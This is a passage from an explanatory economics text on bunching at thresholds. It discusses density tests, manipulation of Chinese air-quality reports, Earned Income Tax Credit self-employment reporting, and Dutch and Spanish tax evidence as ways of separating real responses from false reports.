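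Pakistan's tax records also pose a problem for the argument. Kleven and Waseem describe the bunching there as always very sharp, but they concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real after comparing their taxable income with the wages that employers had reported to the tax authority. A real response can be sharp because an employer and a worker can agree on an exact salary.

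Sharp bunching can also reflect good advice, because a good accountant can place a figure exactly by lawful means. Anagol and colleagues found that small South African firms with paid tax practitioners bunched more sharply than others, mainly because they faced fewer frictions, not because they responded more strongly to tax rates.

#### Diffuse humps from false reports

A factory manager who knows that auditors look for figures just under the threshold can report 24,300 tons one year and 23,700 the next. At a notch, the factory avoids the same charge at either figure, so the only drawback is the added risk that comes with a larger omission. At a kink, by contrast, each dollar hidden below the threshold saves less tax than each dollar hidden above it.

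Some false reports are spread out even when nobody tries to disguise them. If a manager leaves out one fuel invoice worth 1,200 tons, her reported figure drops by 1,200 tons but varies as much as before. Errors in the data can also spread out a cluster of reports. Alvero (2022), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, notes that noise can do this in financial data, for example to the sharp spike in the number of banks just below a regulatory size limit. He therefore looks for a bulge in the running total of banks up to each size, instead of a spike in the number at any one size.

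A sharp break at the threshold is good evidence of false reporting only if the analyst knows that people can't control the activity precisely enough to produce one. It is some evidence for annual emissions that a plant calculates after the year is over, but very weak evidence for headcounts, which employers can control closely. The absence of a sharp break does not rule out false reporting.

### Does the pile measure the response at all?

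In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (2017), Blomquist, Newey and colleagues point out a separate problem: estimating the size of the response, whatever its cause, means finding two unknowns from one equation. The number of people bunched at the threshold depends on the width of the income range they came from and on how many people would have been in each part of that range without the threshold. Neither can be observed, because everyone in the range has moved.

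In the $50,000 example, the calculation assumed that there would have been 200 people per $1,000 without the kink. If there would have been 400, the 200 extra people came from a stretch $500 wide, and the elasticity is 0.07. If there would have been 100, they came from a stretch $2,000 wide, and the elasticity is 0.29. The pile therefore shows that people respond to the tax rate, but not how much. Blomquist and colleagues prove more generally that for any chart with a pile at a kink and any elasticity above zero, some distribution of preferences would produce exactly that chart.

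They tested how much this matters on 1960s tax returns of American married couples, data like those in Saez's 2010 paper. The marginal rate at the threshold rose from zero to an average of 16 percent. Saez assumes that the unobserved density of preferences is a straight line across the gap, and Chetty and co-authors assume a polynomial. The bounds in the last column assume only that the density in the gap lies between its values at the two edges.

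| Window on each side of the kink | Saez's method | Chetty and co-authors' method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

The window is the analyst's choice, and with either method it changes the answer by a factor of about three or more.

Economists have responded in several ways. One is to state an assumption openly, for example that the counterfactual distribution can't rise or fall too steeply, and then report a range of elasticities. Small kinks help under such an assumption because the hidden stretch of the distribution is short. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) shows that if the density can change only at a limited rate, halving the kink halves the ambiguity about the hidden stretch. But fewer people then move,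 so the researcher needs about twice as many taxpayers for the same statistical precision, or four times as many if a large fixed share of people would report the threshold figure anyway. At a kink of a given size, some ambiguity remains no matter how many taxpayers there are.

Blomquist and colleagues prefer to compare two tax schedules. Suppose the person at the 70th percentile reports $60,000 when the rate on a further dollar is 30 percent, and $61,200 when it is 20 percent. If the population's preferences haven't changed, these two incomes belong to the same type of person, and the elasticity is ln(1.02) ÷ ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70), again about 0.15. A change in the rules can also show whether the threshold caused the pile, which matters because many thresholds are round numbers and people like to round. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a schedule that in effect removed the notches, and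 Kleven and Waseem found that the piles below them disappeared.

Dylan Moore argues instead that bunching can be used directly to predict how some changes to tax brackets will affect revenue, without knowing the elasticity. *Bunching at the Kink*, by Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2017), shows the limits of predicting from bunching. It studies older Americans whose drug spending bunches at the point where their insurance becomes less generous. Several economic models fit this bunching but gave very different predictions of what people would spend under another insurance contract.

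None of these replies helps determine whether the reports are true. Even a researcher who knew the counterfactual distribution exactly would learn only how much the reported values had shifted, not whether actual earnings or emissions had shifted with them.

### What other evidence adds

In the concealment model, a report shows only the true amount minus the hidden amount. Researchers need another piece of information to separate the two, and each method of investigation provides a different one.

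| Method | What it adds to the reports |
|---|---|
| Testing for a sudden break at the threshold | How exactly the reports land below it, to compare with how exactly people can control the activity |
| Comparing people who can misreport with people who can't | A group with the same reason to get below the threshold but a much higher cost of concealment |
| Checking other accounts and later outcomes | Quantities that should move with the true amount, such as fuel purchases or the next year's results |
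| Taking a second measurement | A separate figure for the true amount |
| Auditing at random | The hidden amount in a representative sample, and the change in reports when people expect an audit |

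## Testing reports for a break at the threshold

The number of reports can drop at a threshold by chance, especially if there are few reports overall. The *density test* is a statistical test of whether the drop is too large to attribute to chance. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced the version that researchers later applied to Chinese air quality reports.

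### How the density test works

Suppose several thousand factories face the charge on reported emissions above 25,000 tons. The analyst starts with a bar chart of the reports, using very narrow bars. No bar includes reports from both sides of 25,000, because a bar from 24,950 to 25,050 could hide a break.

She then smooths the bars on each side of the threshold separately, because a single curve through all of them would turn a sudden drop into a gentle slope. To estimate the chart's height just below the threshold, she fits a straight line to the bars between 23,000 and 25,000 tons, giving the most weight to those nearest 25,000, and takes the line's height at 25,000. She does the same with the bars between 25,000 and 27,000 to estimate the height just above it.

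Finally, she compares the two heights. McCrary measures the break as

*θ* = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below),

which is zero if there is no break. Suppose the heights are 150 and 300 reports per 2,000 tons. Then *θ* is ln(0.5), or −0.69. McCrary's formula for the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, gives

√[4.8 × (1 ÷ 150 + 1 ÷ 300)] = 0.22.

The break is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a tenth as many factories, the heights would be 15 and 30, the standard error would be 0.69, and the analyst could not distinguish the same drop from chance.

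The width of the bars hardly affects the result as long as they are narrow. The *bandwidth*, the 2,000-ton range on each side that she uses to fit the line, affects it much more. If the bandwidth is too wide, a straight line may fit the chart badly and create a false break or hide a real one, while a line fitted over too narrow a range depends on very few reports. McCrary gives a formula for choosing the bandwidth, but he thinks researchers do better to choose it themselves by looking at the chart and to disclose how far they departed from the formula.

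McCrary tried the test on two kinds of votes. In 16,917 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, he found no significant break at the point where the Democratic candidate wins, as one would expect if thousands of voters can't coordinate and officials count honestly. But in 35,052 votes by House members, he found a large break at 50 percent (*θ* = 0.52). Bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

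That break could appear even if the members' votes were counted correctly. Members can trade votes, and the bills most likely to reach the floor are those expected to pass narrowly. The tally can be controlled exactly, like a French employer's headcount. A city has less precise control over its air pollution because so much of it depends on the weather, which makes a break in pollution reports better evidence of false reporting.

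### Why an index of 100 mattered

From 2000, large Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index from 0 (clean air) to 500. Each city averaged its monitoring stations' readings of sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) over 24 hours. A formula converted each average to an index value, and the highest of the three became the city's index for the day. A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". PM10 usually had the highest value, and for PM10 an index of 100 meant 150 micrograms per cubic meter of air.

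Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe how these days affected officials' careers. Every year the national government graded 113 cities on their environmental performance, and the results counted in decisions about promotion. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors received all 20 points for air quality if more than 85 percent of its days were blue-sky days, and none if fewer than 30 percent were. In between, the score was

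20 × (share of blue-sky days − 30%) ÷ 55%.

One more blue-sky day a year was therefore worth about a tenth of a point. The credit for each day had a notch at 100, since days at 20 and 100 earned the same amount and days at 101 and 400 earned nothing.

Cities could also compete for a national "model city" award, which required at least 80 percent blue-sky days from 2003 and at least 85 percent from 2007. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013) points out that the local environmental offices that reported the index were part of the city governments. The national ministry could not check every city's figure every day.

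### The first evidence

In 2008 Steven Andrews, a consultant, drew public attention to Beijing's air quality figures. He attributed the city's reported improvement since 2002 to two changes: many readings had shifted from just above the standard to just below it, and in 2006 the city had moved some monitoring stations to less polluted areas. In *Seeing Through the Smog*, a follow-up covering other cities, he counted the days on either side of the cutoff. He reasoned that a city should have about as many days with readings between 96 and 100 as between 101 and 105.

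| City and year | Days at 96–100 | Days at 101–105 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2001 | 12 | 12 |
| Beijing, 2006 | 50 | 2 |
| Beijing, 2007 | 57 | 5 |
| Xian, 2000 | 21 | 20 |
| Xian, 2007 | 48 | 0 |
| Chengdu, 2007 | 52 | 0 |

A natural cause is unlikely because the same cities had balanced counts in the early years. Readings from individual stations in Beijing changed in the same way. In 2003 an index of 100 was about as common as 101. The next year Beijing set annual targets for each station, and in 2007 22 stations reported 191 daily values of exactly 100 and none of 101. A Beijing environmental official denied any tricks and praised the city's scientific equipment, but someone can still change a figure after accurate equipment records it.

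Moving stations to cleaner sites lowers readings across the whole range, so it doesn't by itself produce a break at 100. According to Live from Beijing's *problems with the "blue sky day" metric* (2008), a blog post on Andrews's paper, Beijing reported average PM10 of 149 micrograms in 2007, and the original stations would have given about 161. The post notes that new national rules in 2006 set minimum distances between monitors and roads, so Beijing may have had a legitimate reason to move the stations. It says Beijing's count of blue-sky days was biased, but argues against concluding that the air had not improved at all.

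Andrews did not formally test whether chance could explain the pattern, but Chen and colleagues did, using 126,688 daily reports from 37 large cities between June 2000 and October 2009. They counted 1,367 reports of 99, 1,005 of 100 and 509 of 101. They found a significant break at 100 with both McCrary's test and a simpler one that compares each histogram bar with the average of its two neighbors.

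The break was larger after 2003, when the model-city rule set a numerical target. Chen and colleagues caution that they also had more data for the later years, and that the simpler test gives a larger result when there are more reports. The timing of the reports gave them more direct evidence of a link to the award. Winning cities that were close to the target were less likely to report an index just above 100 in the fourth quarter of the winning year or the year before. This could also reflect real effort, because some local governments shut factories late in the year to meet their targets.

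### Why Ghanem and Zhang tested concentrations

The index's conversion formula can produce a break in a density test even if every city reports honestly. It may have caused the second break that Chen and colleagues found at 50, where the count rose from 1,408 reports of 50 to 2,034 reports of 51. Each index point covers one microgram of PM10 below 50 but two from 50 to 200, so more days would fall on each point above 50 than below it.

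Ghanem and Zhang avoided the problem with confidential data on the concentrations themselves, for all three pollutants in 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. The conversion at 100 differs by pollutant:

| Pollutant | Micrograms per index point just below 100 | Micrograms per index point just above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| PM10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 2 | 6.5 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The conversion formula doesn't change at 100 for PM10, so it cannot explain the break there. For sulfur dioxide, accurate reporting would produce roughly three times as many days at 101 as at 100, which could easily hide falsification. Ghanem and Zhang found suspicious breaks in sulfur dioxide in 19 cities when they tested concentrations, but in only four when they tested the index.

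Ghanem and Zhang list 61 cities as suspicious for PM10, or 55 percent of those they could test. At their main bandwidth, 52 of the 61 meet the usual 5 percent significance level, just under half of all the cities tested. Chance alone would produce five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing had clear breaks, and Shanghai had none. When Ghanem and Zhang repeated the test at 100 and 200 micrograms, where officials had nothing to gain, they found almost no breaks.

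Ghanem and Zhang write in their introduction that they found no such evidence for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, but 19 cities had breaks in sulfur dioxide, which is too many to be explained by chance. Sulfur dioxide caused about 9 percent of the days that missed the standard, so some cities had a reason to understate it. Nitrogen dioxide caused only 0.2 percent of those days, and so few readings exceeded its cutoff that the test is unreliable for it.

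In their results, eleven cities also have a significant PM10 break in the opposite direction, with too many readings just above 150 micrograms. No official gains by reporting a worse day, so something else must cause some of the breaks, which is a reason for caution about the weaker cases. One possible cause is the treatment of readings of exactly 150. Such a day counts as a blue-sky day, but the formula in Ghanem and Zhang's appendix places it on the upper side of the threshold. A city that rounded its bad days down to exactly 150 could therefore appear to have a break in the wrong direction.

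The choice of bandwidth also changes the conclusion for some cities. Weifang's break is 0.8 standard errors at the narrowest of three bandwidths and 4.2 at the widest. Beijing's is between 7.8 and 9.1 at all three.

### Why a driving ban should not cause a break

Chinese cities sometimes banned cars from the roads, closed factories or required cleaner fuel to get more blue-sky days. These are real responses, and Ghanem and Zhang don't count them as manipulation. They argue that such measures could produce bunching below the cutoff but not a break, because a city can't control its pollution precisely, just as a factory can't plan its annual emissions to the ton.

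Suppose a city orders closures that lower expected PM10 to 140 micrograms, and weather makes the actual level vary with a standard deviation of 20. About 31 percent of such days will still exceed the cutoff of 150. For every 100 days at 149 micrograms there will be about 95 at 151, so a chart of the number of days at each level slopes down gently through the cutoff. Averaging over many polluters and several stations should smooth it further.

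An official might watch the running average and react before the day ends. The daily figure covered the 24 hours up to noon. If the average stood at 155 micrograms at 9 a.m., the last three hours would have to average 115 to bring the day down to 150. A driving ban is unlikely to clean a whole city's air that quickly.

But an official could hit the cutoff exactly by leaving out bad hours, much like the plant operator who switches off the monitor on bad days. The rules required only 12 valid hours of PM10 readings a day, and Ghanem and Zhang note that a city could blame the gaps on faulty equipment. Suppose 24 hourly readings average 156, and the two worst are 222 each. Without those two, the average is exactly 150. Ghanem and Zhang count hiding bad data as manipulation, so a break could come from omitted hours or from falsified numbers.

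### Clear, still days

The density test can't show which kinds of days officials misreport. To find out, Ghanem and Zhang used 13 pairs of cities in which both cities were in the same province and each was the other's nearest neighbor. They compared the index values within each pair on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain, using data from weather stations whose staff had no stake in the air quality scores. If two cities have the same air in the same weather, their index values should have the same distribution.

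The distributions differed in nine pairs under at least some weather conditions, mostly when visibility was high and the wind was low. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that residents are less likely to doubt a good report on a clear day, and that pollution on such a day is more likely to be close to the cutoff, where a small change is enough to cross it. Strong wind disperses the pollution, so officials have less need to cheat.

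This evidence rests on a strong assumption, because two neighboring cities may differ in their industries or their distance from the sea, and the difference may matter more in some weather than in others. The comparison also doesn't show which city in a pair misreported, and it can miss breaks. Changchun has a large break in the density test, but its index values did not differ significantly from neighboring Jilin's. Of the four pairs without differences, only one, Wuhu and Maanshan, also passed the density test at every bandwidth.

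### How many days were false

Even a small break can be highly statistically significant in a city with a lot of data, so the density test is a poor guide to how many days a city misreported. *Turning a Blind Eye?* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2018) presents a way to estimate that number.

The researchers assumed that officials falsified only days close to the cutoff, so a day truly between 150 and 180 micrograms might be reported as between 135 and 150. Under this assumption, individual readings between 135 and 180 are unreliable, but the total number of days in that range is correct. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to that total and to the readings outside the range, then used it to estimate how many days were truly at or below 150. If a city reports 300 blue-sky days and the curve predicts 288, the estimate is 12 false days, or 4 percent of those reported.

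Across 111 cities from 2001 to 2010, the average was 3.1 percent, or about 8.5 days a year. Under the 2006–2010 scoring rule, 8.5 extra days would add less than one point out of 20. The published version, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), gives higher figures for Beijing, at between 4 and 16.8 percent of reported blue-sky days each year and about 208 days over the decade. The other cities that reported throughout the decade averaged about 94 days, and the highest had 396.

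Like any estimate of a counterfactual distribution, these numbers depend on the curve having the right shape where nobody can check it. The method may also count some honest days as false. If a city closed factories only when it expected to miss the standard narrowly, real improvements would move days from just above 150 to just below it. But the method leaves out larger lies and any gains from well-placed stations.

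Ghanem and colleagues also tested which characteristics of city leaders predicted false days. Out of 48 characteristics of mayors and Communist Party secretaries, their statistical procedure selected only one predictor: whether the party secretary, the most powerful official in a city, had attended an elite university. Cities led by such secretaries had about 2.4 more false days a year. More manipulation went with a higher chance of promotion for these secretaries, but a lower chance for the others. That fits the idea that career incentives drove the misreporting, but it is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that any secretary ordered a false report.

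### What the test can miss

The test can miss misreporting when samples are small. In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 observations, chance typically moved the estimated break by 0.18. At that sample size, reports just above the threshold would have to be about 30 percent scarcer than those just below it for the test to detect a break. With 50,000 observations, a gap of 7 percent would be enough. Ghanem and Zhang pooled ten years of daily data for each city, so a city that cheated in only one or two years might go undetected. A factory that files one emissions report a year could never be tested on its own.

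A test for a break at the threshold would miss a city that subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift to the left without a break. Ghanem and Zhang consider such schemes unlikely, partly because cities had to report every day and couldn't plan the shape of ten years of data in advance. Stoerk (2015) looked for misreporting in Chinese air data both at the cutoff and away from it.

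The test can detect false figures even when a city spreads them out. Suppose a city has 100 days that are truly at 151 micrograms and reports 60 of them as lower, scattered between 120 and 150. There is no spike just below the cutoff, but the count at 151 still falls from 100 days to 40. To avoid a break, the city would have to report days at 151 honestly and falsify only days at higher levels, such as 165 or 170, which are riskier to disguise.

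Looking for a break at the threshold can miss changes made in both directions. McCrary gives the example of teachers who grade a test that decides who must attend summer school. If they raise some students' scores above the pass mark and lower the same number of others below it, the chart of scores shows no break there. This is a minor concern for blue-sky days and emissions charges, where everyone wants a lower number.

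**Rounding.** Because cities published the index in whole numbers, Chen and colleagues could calculate PM10 from it only in steps of two micrograms over most of the range. With bars one microgram wide, many were empty, and the simpler test showed breaks all over the chart. The break at 150 remained when they widened the bars to two micrograms.

In 2007 Beijing reported 57 days with pollution just below the cutoff and five just above. If the true split was even, there were 31 of each, and about 26 of the 57 reports were false. The chart doesn't show which ones were false, or whether a station operator, the city's environmental office or someone more senior changed them. Ghanem and Zhang write that convicting a manipulator would take an independent, direct measure of the pollution.

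## Comparing people who can misreport with people who cannot

A chart of reports doesn't show which factories could have falsified them. Suppose 1,000 of the factories that face the 25,000-ton charge calculate their own emissions, and another 1,000 have sealed meters that send readings straight to the regulator. The first group has 90 more reports just below the threshold than it would have without the charge, and the second group has 20 more. The metered factories can't have invented their figures, so their 20 extra reports come from real cuts or lawful rearrangements. If the other factories responded in the same lawful ways at the same rate, 20 of their 90 extra reports are genuine and 70 are false.

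This subtraction works only if the two groups have the same reason to get below the threshold and can change their activity equally easily. Otherwise, some of the 70 could also reflect real changes in activity.

Economists have mostly compared employees with the self-employed. American employers report each worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form W-2, so an employee who enters a different figure creates a mismatch. Self-employed people report their own revenue and expenses, often with no other record for the IRS to check.

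### Why some people report more than they earned

Much of the evidence concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners. The credit grows with earnings up to a first kink, stays at its maximum over a range called the plateau, and then shrinks. For a family with one child, it grows by 34 cents for each dollar earned until earnings reach $8,580 (in 2008 dollars), where it reaches its maximum of about $2,917.

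Unlike most taxes, this credit gives people below the first kink a reason to report more income. Suppose a single mother of one earns $5,000 as a cashier, which entitles her to a credit of $1,700. If she also reports $3,580 from cleaning houses, whether or not she earned it, her credit rises by $1,217. She owes self-employment tax on the cleaning income, which Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, put at an effective 14.1 percent, or $505. Reporting the cleaning income therefore gains her $712.

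Above $8,580 the credit stops growing but the self-employment tax continues, so reporting another $1,000 of cleaning income would cost a self-employed parent $141. She therefore gains most by reporting $8,580, whether she really earned $5,000 or $10,000.

Some of the added income is real. Garin and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly a third of Americans had some informal income. If the cashier had been babysitting for cash without telling the IRS, the credit would give her a reason to report that income.

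### The pile among the self-employed

The bunching Saez found at the first kink was entirely among the self-employed. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) reran his code on tax returns from 1995 to 2004, then repeated the estimates with a different method of removing the random scatter around the kink.

| Group | Elasticity of reported income, Saez's procedure | Elasticity, other treatment of scatter |
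|---|---|---|
| All filers | 0.235 | 0.426 |
| Self-employed | 0.933 | 0.854 |
| Self-employed, married | 0.391 | 1.102 |
| Self-employed, not married | 1.260 | 0.784 |

With either method, reported income is more responsive among the self-employed than among all filers, but the ratio falls from four with the first method to two with the second. The comparison by marital status is less reliable, because which group responds more depends on the method. Bertanha and colleagues also calculated bounds by limiting the slope of the counterfactual distribution. For the self-employed, the bounds are 0.77 to 1.30 under a strict limit. Under a looser one, the lower bound is 0.66 and there is no upper bound.

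An elasticity near 0.9 would be very high for how much people work, but it is more plausible for a figure they report on a form, as in Saez's evasion model.

### What wage earners did

Few employees can set their annual pay to the dollar, so any effect of the credit on their work would be spread across a range of earnings. The lack of a pile among wage earners therefore doesn't show that the credit has no effect on work. To detect an effect, a researcher has to know what wages would have been without the credit.

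*Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Friedman and Saez, 2012) estimated the Earned Income Tax Credit's effect on earnings using places where people seemed not to know how the credit worked. It used tax records from 1996 to 2009 covering more than 75 million eligible people with children. It measured local knowledge by the share of people claiming the credit who had self-employment income and reported total earnings exactly at the first kink. That share was 7.4 percent in Chicago and 0.6 percent in Rapid City, South Dakota. Bunching nationwide nearly tripled between 1996 and 2009.

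A high share could also mean that people in Chicago were less honest, or that the IRS checked them less. The economists tested this by following people who moved. Those who went from a low-bunching area to a high-bunching one began to report incomes that brought larger refunds, while those who moved the other way kept their larger refunds. This suggests learning, because people keep what they know when they move, whereas a difference in enforcement should affect movers in both directions. Local rates of tax compliance explained little of the variation in bunching.

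In areas with little bunching, self-employed people reported about the same incomes before and after the birth of a first child, even though the child entitled them to a much larger credit. They could have misreported as easily as people in Chicago. A group that does not bunch at a threshold may therefore be honest, or it may not know where the threshold is.

Chetty and colleagues then studied wages on W-2 forms, which employees can't easily falsify. They compared wages before and after the birth of a first child, since people without children get almost no credit. A baby affects how much parents work for many reasons besides the credit, but these should be similar in high- and low-knowledge neighborhoods. Wages in the two groups followed each other closely until the birth. Afterward, wages in the high-knowledge neighborhoods became more concentrated around the plateau, where the credit is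 largest. The birth of a third child, which didn't affect the credit in those years, produced no such divergence.

These changes correspond to an elasticity of wage earnings of 0.21 in the range where the credit grows, and 0.58 in the tenth of neighborhoods where people knew the most about the credit. About three quarters of the resulting increase in refunds came from people who changed how much they earned rather than whether they worked. The estimates would be too low if people in low-knowledge areas partly understood the credit.

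So the credit changed real work in a group with no visible pile. In the factory example, the metered plants might also have made cuts that were too scattered to show up as 20 extra reports. Comparing the piles can help explain the sharp cluster of reports, but it can't measure the full real response in either group.

### Control over reports and control over work

A house cleaner can turn down jobs in December once her income reaches $8,580, while a cashier has less say over her shifts. The self-employed might therefore bunch more than employees even if everyone reported their income truthfully.

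Self-employed people also have more ways to lawfully retime income, such as sending an invoice in January instead of December. Dekker, Strohmaier and Bosch (2016), in *A Data-Driven Procedure to Determine the Bunching Window*, cite Le Maire and Schjerning's finding that shifting income between years explains 50 to 70 percent of the bunching among self-employed people in Denmark. A researcher who attributed all of that bunching to false reports would have been wrong about at least half of it.

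The comparison is also difficult because people can choose their group. A cashier who reports income from cleaning houses becomes self-employed in the tax data. The comparison group keeps only employees who reported no such income, so the absence of a pile near the threshold among them partly reflects how researchers sort the returns.

Tax audits provide more direct evidence about bunching in the United States than a chart of incomes does, because auditors can ask for invoices and bank statements. Chetty and colleagues cite their own analysis of audit data, which found that noncompliance was the main cause of the sharp bunching among the self-employed.

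*The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) compares people whom the IRS audited by mail with similar people it didn't audit. The audited people were less likely to have wages on record in later years. The drop was larger for wages they reported themselves than for wages a third party reported, and larger at incomes that bring the maximum credit. This pattern fits false reporting but doesn't prove it. The IRS often denied the credit because people didn't answer its letters or sent too little evidence, and some of them may have been entitled to it. Wages reported by third parties also fell, which false entries on the taxpayers' own returns wouldn't explain.

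#### Births around New Year's Eve

Garin and colleagues held work constant by comparing parents whose children were born just before and just after the new year. A child born on December 31 counts toward the credit for the whole year that is ending, while a child born the next day doesn't count until the following year. Suppose two women each earned $5,000 in wages and had a first baby, one on December 27 and the other on January 6. When they file their returns in the spring, the first can gain by reporting additional income and the second can't. Neither can change how much she worked in the year that has ended, so any difference between such parents in reported self-employment income must come from reporting.

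The researchers compared first births within about two weeks of the end of the tax years 2011 to 2018, leaving out the days closest to New Year in case parents or hospitals had moved deliveries. A birth before the end of the year raised the share of parents who reported self-employment income by 1.5 percentage points. It had no effect on the share with wages from an employer or with contract payments that firms reported to the IRS. The increase came entirely from parents whose wages were low enough that they gained by reporting more income.

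Parents who knew their income might still have timed births to get a larger credit. If many had, parents on the December side of the cutoff would have had wages that entitled them to larger credits. Garin and colleagues calculated the credit each parent's wages would have earned and found no significant difference at the cutoff.

The test removes the objection about flexible hours, but it doesn't distinguish invented income from real cash income that parents would otherwise have left out. A search for bunching can also miss most of the added reports, because only a small minority produced a total exactly at a kink. Some people may have entered what they had earned, and others may have avoided the best figure because it might look suspicious to an auditor.

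The response grew as knowledge of the credit spread. Among parents with wages in the range where the credit grows, the effect of a December birth rose from about 1 percentage point in 2000 to more than 5 in 2014. Mortenson and Whitten (2020), in *Bunching to Maximize Tax Credits*, counted 134,300 people bunching at American tax kinks in 1996 and 866,600 in 2014, nearly all at kinks that maximize a credit. Some taxpayers reported the refund-maximizing income in consecutive years even though it had moved to a different kink, which would be hard to do by adjusting only working hours.

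These reports also distorted statistics about work. The share of American workers who reported self-employment income to the IRS rose by about 2 percentage points between 2000 and 2014, while the main labor force survey showed no increase. Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025) conclude that the increase came mainly from self-reported earnings among people who gained from a larger credit. Some economists had suspected that the survey was missing new "gig" jobs, such as driving for an app, but after 2005 the increase was not associated with changes in what firms reported paying to gig and other contract workers.

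### Wage earners who bunch through deductions

Employees can bunch too, even when an employer reports all their income. Dekker and colleagues studied the top Dutch tax threshold, about €56,000 in 2013, where the rate on additional income rose from 42 to 52 percent. Using tax data from 2003 to 2013, they found an excess of employees near the threshold equal to 1.77 times the number expected in a €100 range of income. For the self-employed, the excess was 3.95 times the expected number.

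Dutch employers withhold tax from wages, which makes systematic evasion difficult. Employees can still lower their taxable income without working less, because the tax authority applies the threshold to income after deductions, and partners can divide some deductions between them as they like. The largest of these is mortgage interest.

Suppose one partner earns €62,000, the other earns €61,000, and they pay €10,000 in mortgage interest. If the first partner deducts all of it, €6,000 saves tax at 52 percent and the other €4,000 at only 42 percent. If she deducts €6,000 and her partner deducts the rest, the whole €10,000 saves tax at 52 percent, and the couple pays €400 less. Her taxable income is then exactly €56,000, although neither partner has worked less or reported anything false.

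Almost 88 percent of the employees near the threshold in 2011 claimed mortgage interest, but this is weak evidence on its own because many well-paid people have mortgages. The way couples divided the deduction is stronger evidence. The higher earner generally claimed 75 to 80 percent of it, but that share dropped suddenly around the threshold, as it would if higher earners were passing the rest to their partners.

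Dekker and colleagues also looked for signs that people worked less to get down to the threshold. Those who did should have higher hourly wages than others who work the same number of hours, but the researchers found no significant difference. The test is indirect, and they lacked the data to run it for the self-employed.

The Dutch figures also show why the gap between employees and the self-employed is a poor measure of false reporting. The excess differed by 2.18 between those two groups (3.95 against 1.77), but it differed more between women (5.03) and men (1.70). The self-employed made up 14 percent of the sample, so employers reported the wages of most people of both sexes. Dekker and colleagues suggest that women are more often the second earner in a couple and respond more strongly to taxes.

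## Checking reports against other accounts and later outcomes

Even without a comparison group, a researcher can check a report against other figures the company files. Companies that report their sales usually report their purchases, payroll and profit too, and these should be consistent with each other. A bakery that sells less bread buys less flour, but if it only reports selling less, it still buys the same amount, and its flour bill looks too large for its reported sales.

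Suppose a company faces closer tax inspection once its sales exceed €6 million. It has sales of €6.25 million a year, spends €5 million on materials and €625,000 on wages, and wants to report sales of €5.9 million.

| What the company does | Reported sales | Reported materials | Reported wages | Materials ÷ sales | Wages ÷ sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €6.25m | €5.00m | €0.625m | 80.0% | 10.0% |
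| Sells less | €5.90m | €4.72m | €0.590m | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Hides sales | €5.90m | €5.00m | €0.625m | 84.7% | 10.6% |
| Hides sales, overstates materials and understates wages | €5.90m | €5.10m | €0.500m | 86.4% | 8.5% |

Each change in the last row can save tax. Invented purchases reduce both taxable profit and value-added tax (VAT), which a company owes on its sales minus its purchases. Hiding wages saves payroll tax but raises taxable profit, so it can be worthwhile where payroll tax is higher than the tax on profit.

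A researcher who sees only one set of accounts doesn't know what the company's ratios would have been if it hadn't responded to the threshold. Researchers usually address this by comparing the average ratios of companies just below the threshold with those of companies just above it.

### Spanish firms below the large-taxpayer line

In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a special unit to monitor companies with annual revenue above €6 million. The unit has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority, and better qualified ones. Tax rates and filing requirements are the same above and below the threshold, so only how closely companies are audited changes there.

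Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007 and found clear bunching below €6 million. The cut in reported revenue averaged €94,000 across all the firms near enough to €6 million to respond. The firms that did respond cut it by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

Firms did not bunch below another revenue threshold, although staying under it would have lowered their corporate tax rate by five percentage points. They apparently cared more about avoiding auditors than about paying a lower rate. That preference would be odd for a company with accurate books, although an audit takes up an honest company's time too.

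The predictions for the ratios differ slightly from the example because firms that hold down their sales are unlike the other firms below the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez assume that larger firms are more productive and so need fewer inputs for each euro of sales. If some of these larger firms cut production to get below €6 million, they lower the average ratios there, and both ratios should jump up at the threshold.

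| Explanation | Materials ÷ sales, going from below to above €6 million | Wages ÷ sales, going from below to above €6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Firms produce less | Rises | Rises |
| Firms hide sales | Falls | Falls |
| Firms hide sales, overstate materials and understate wages | Falls | Rises |
| **Observed** | **Falls, from almost 80% to 78%** | **Rises, from 10% to 11%** |

Real cuts in production therefore can't be the whole explanation, though some of the firms may actually have sold less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez use the ratios to rule out explanations, not to measure how much each one contributed.

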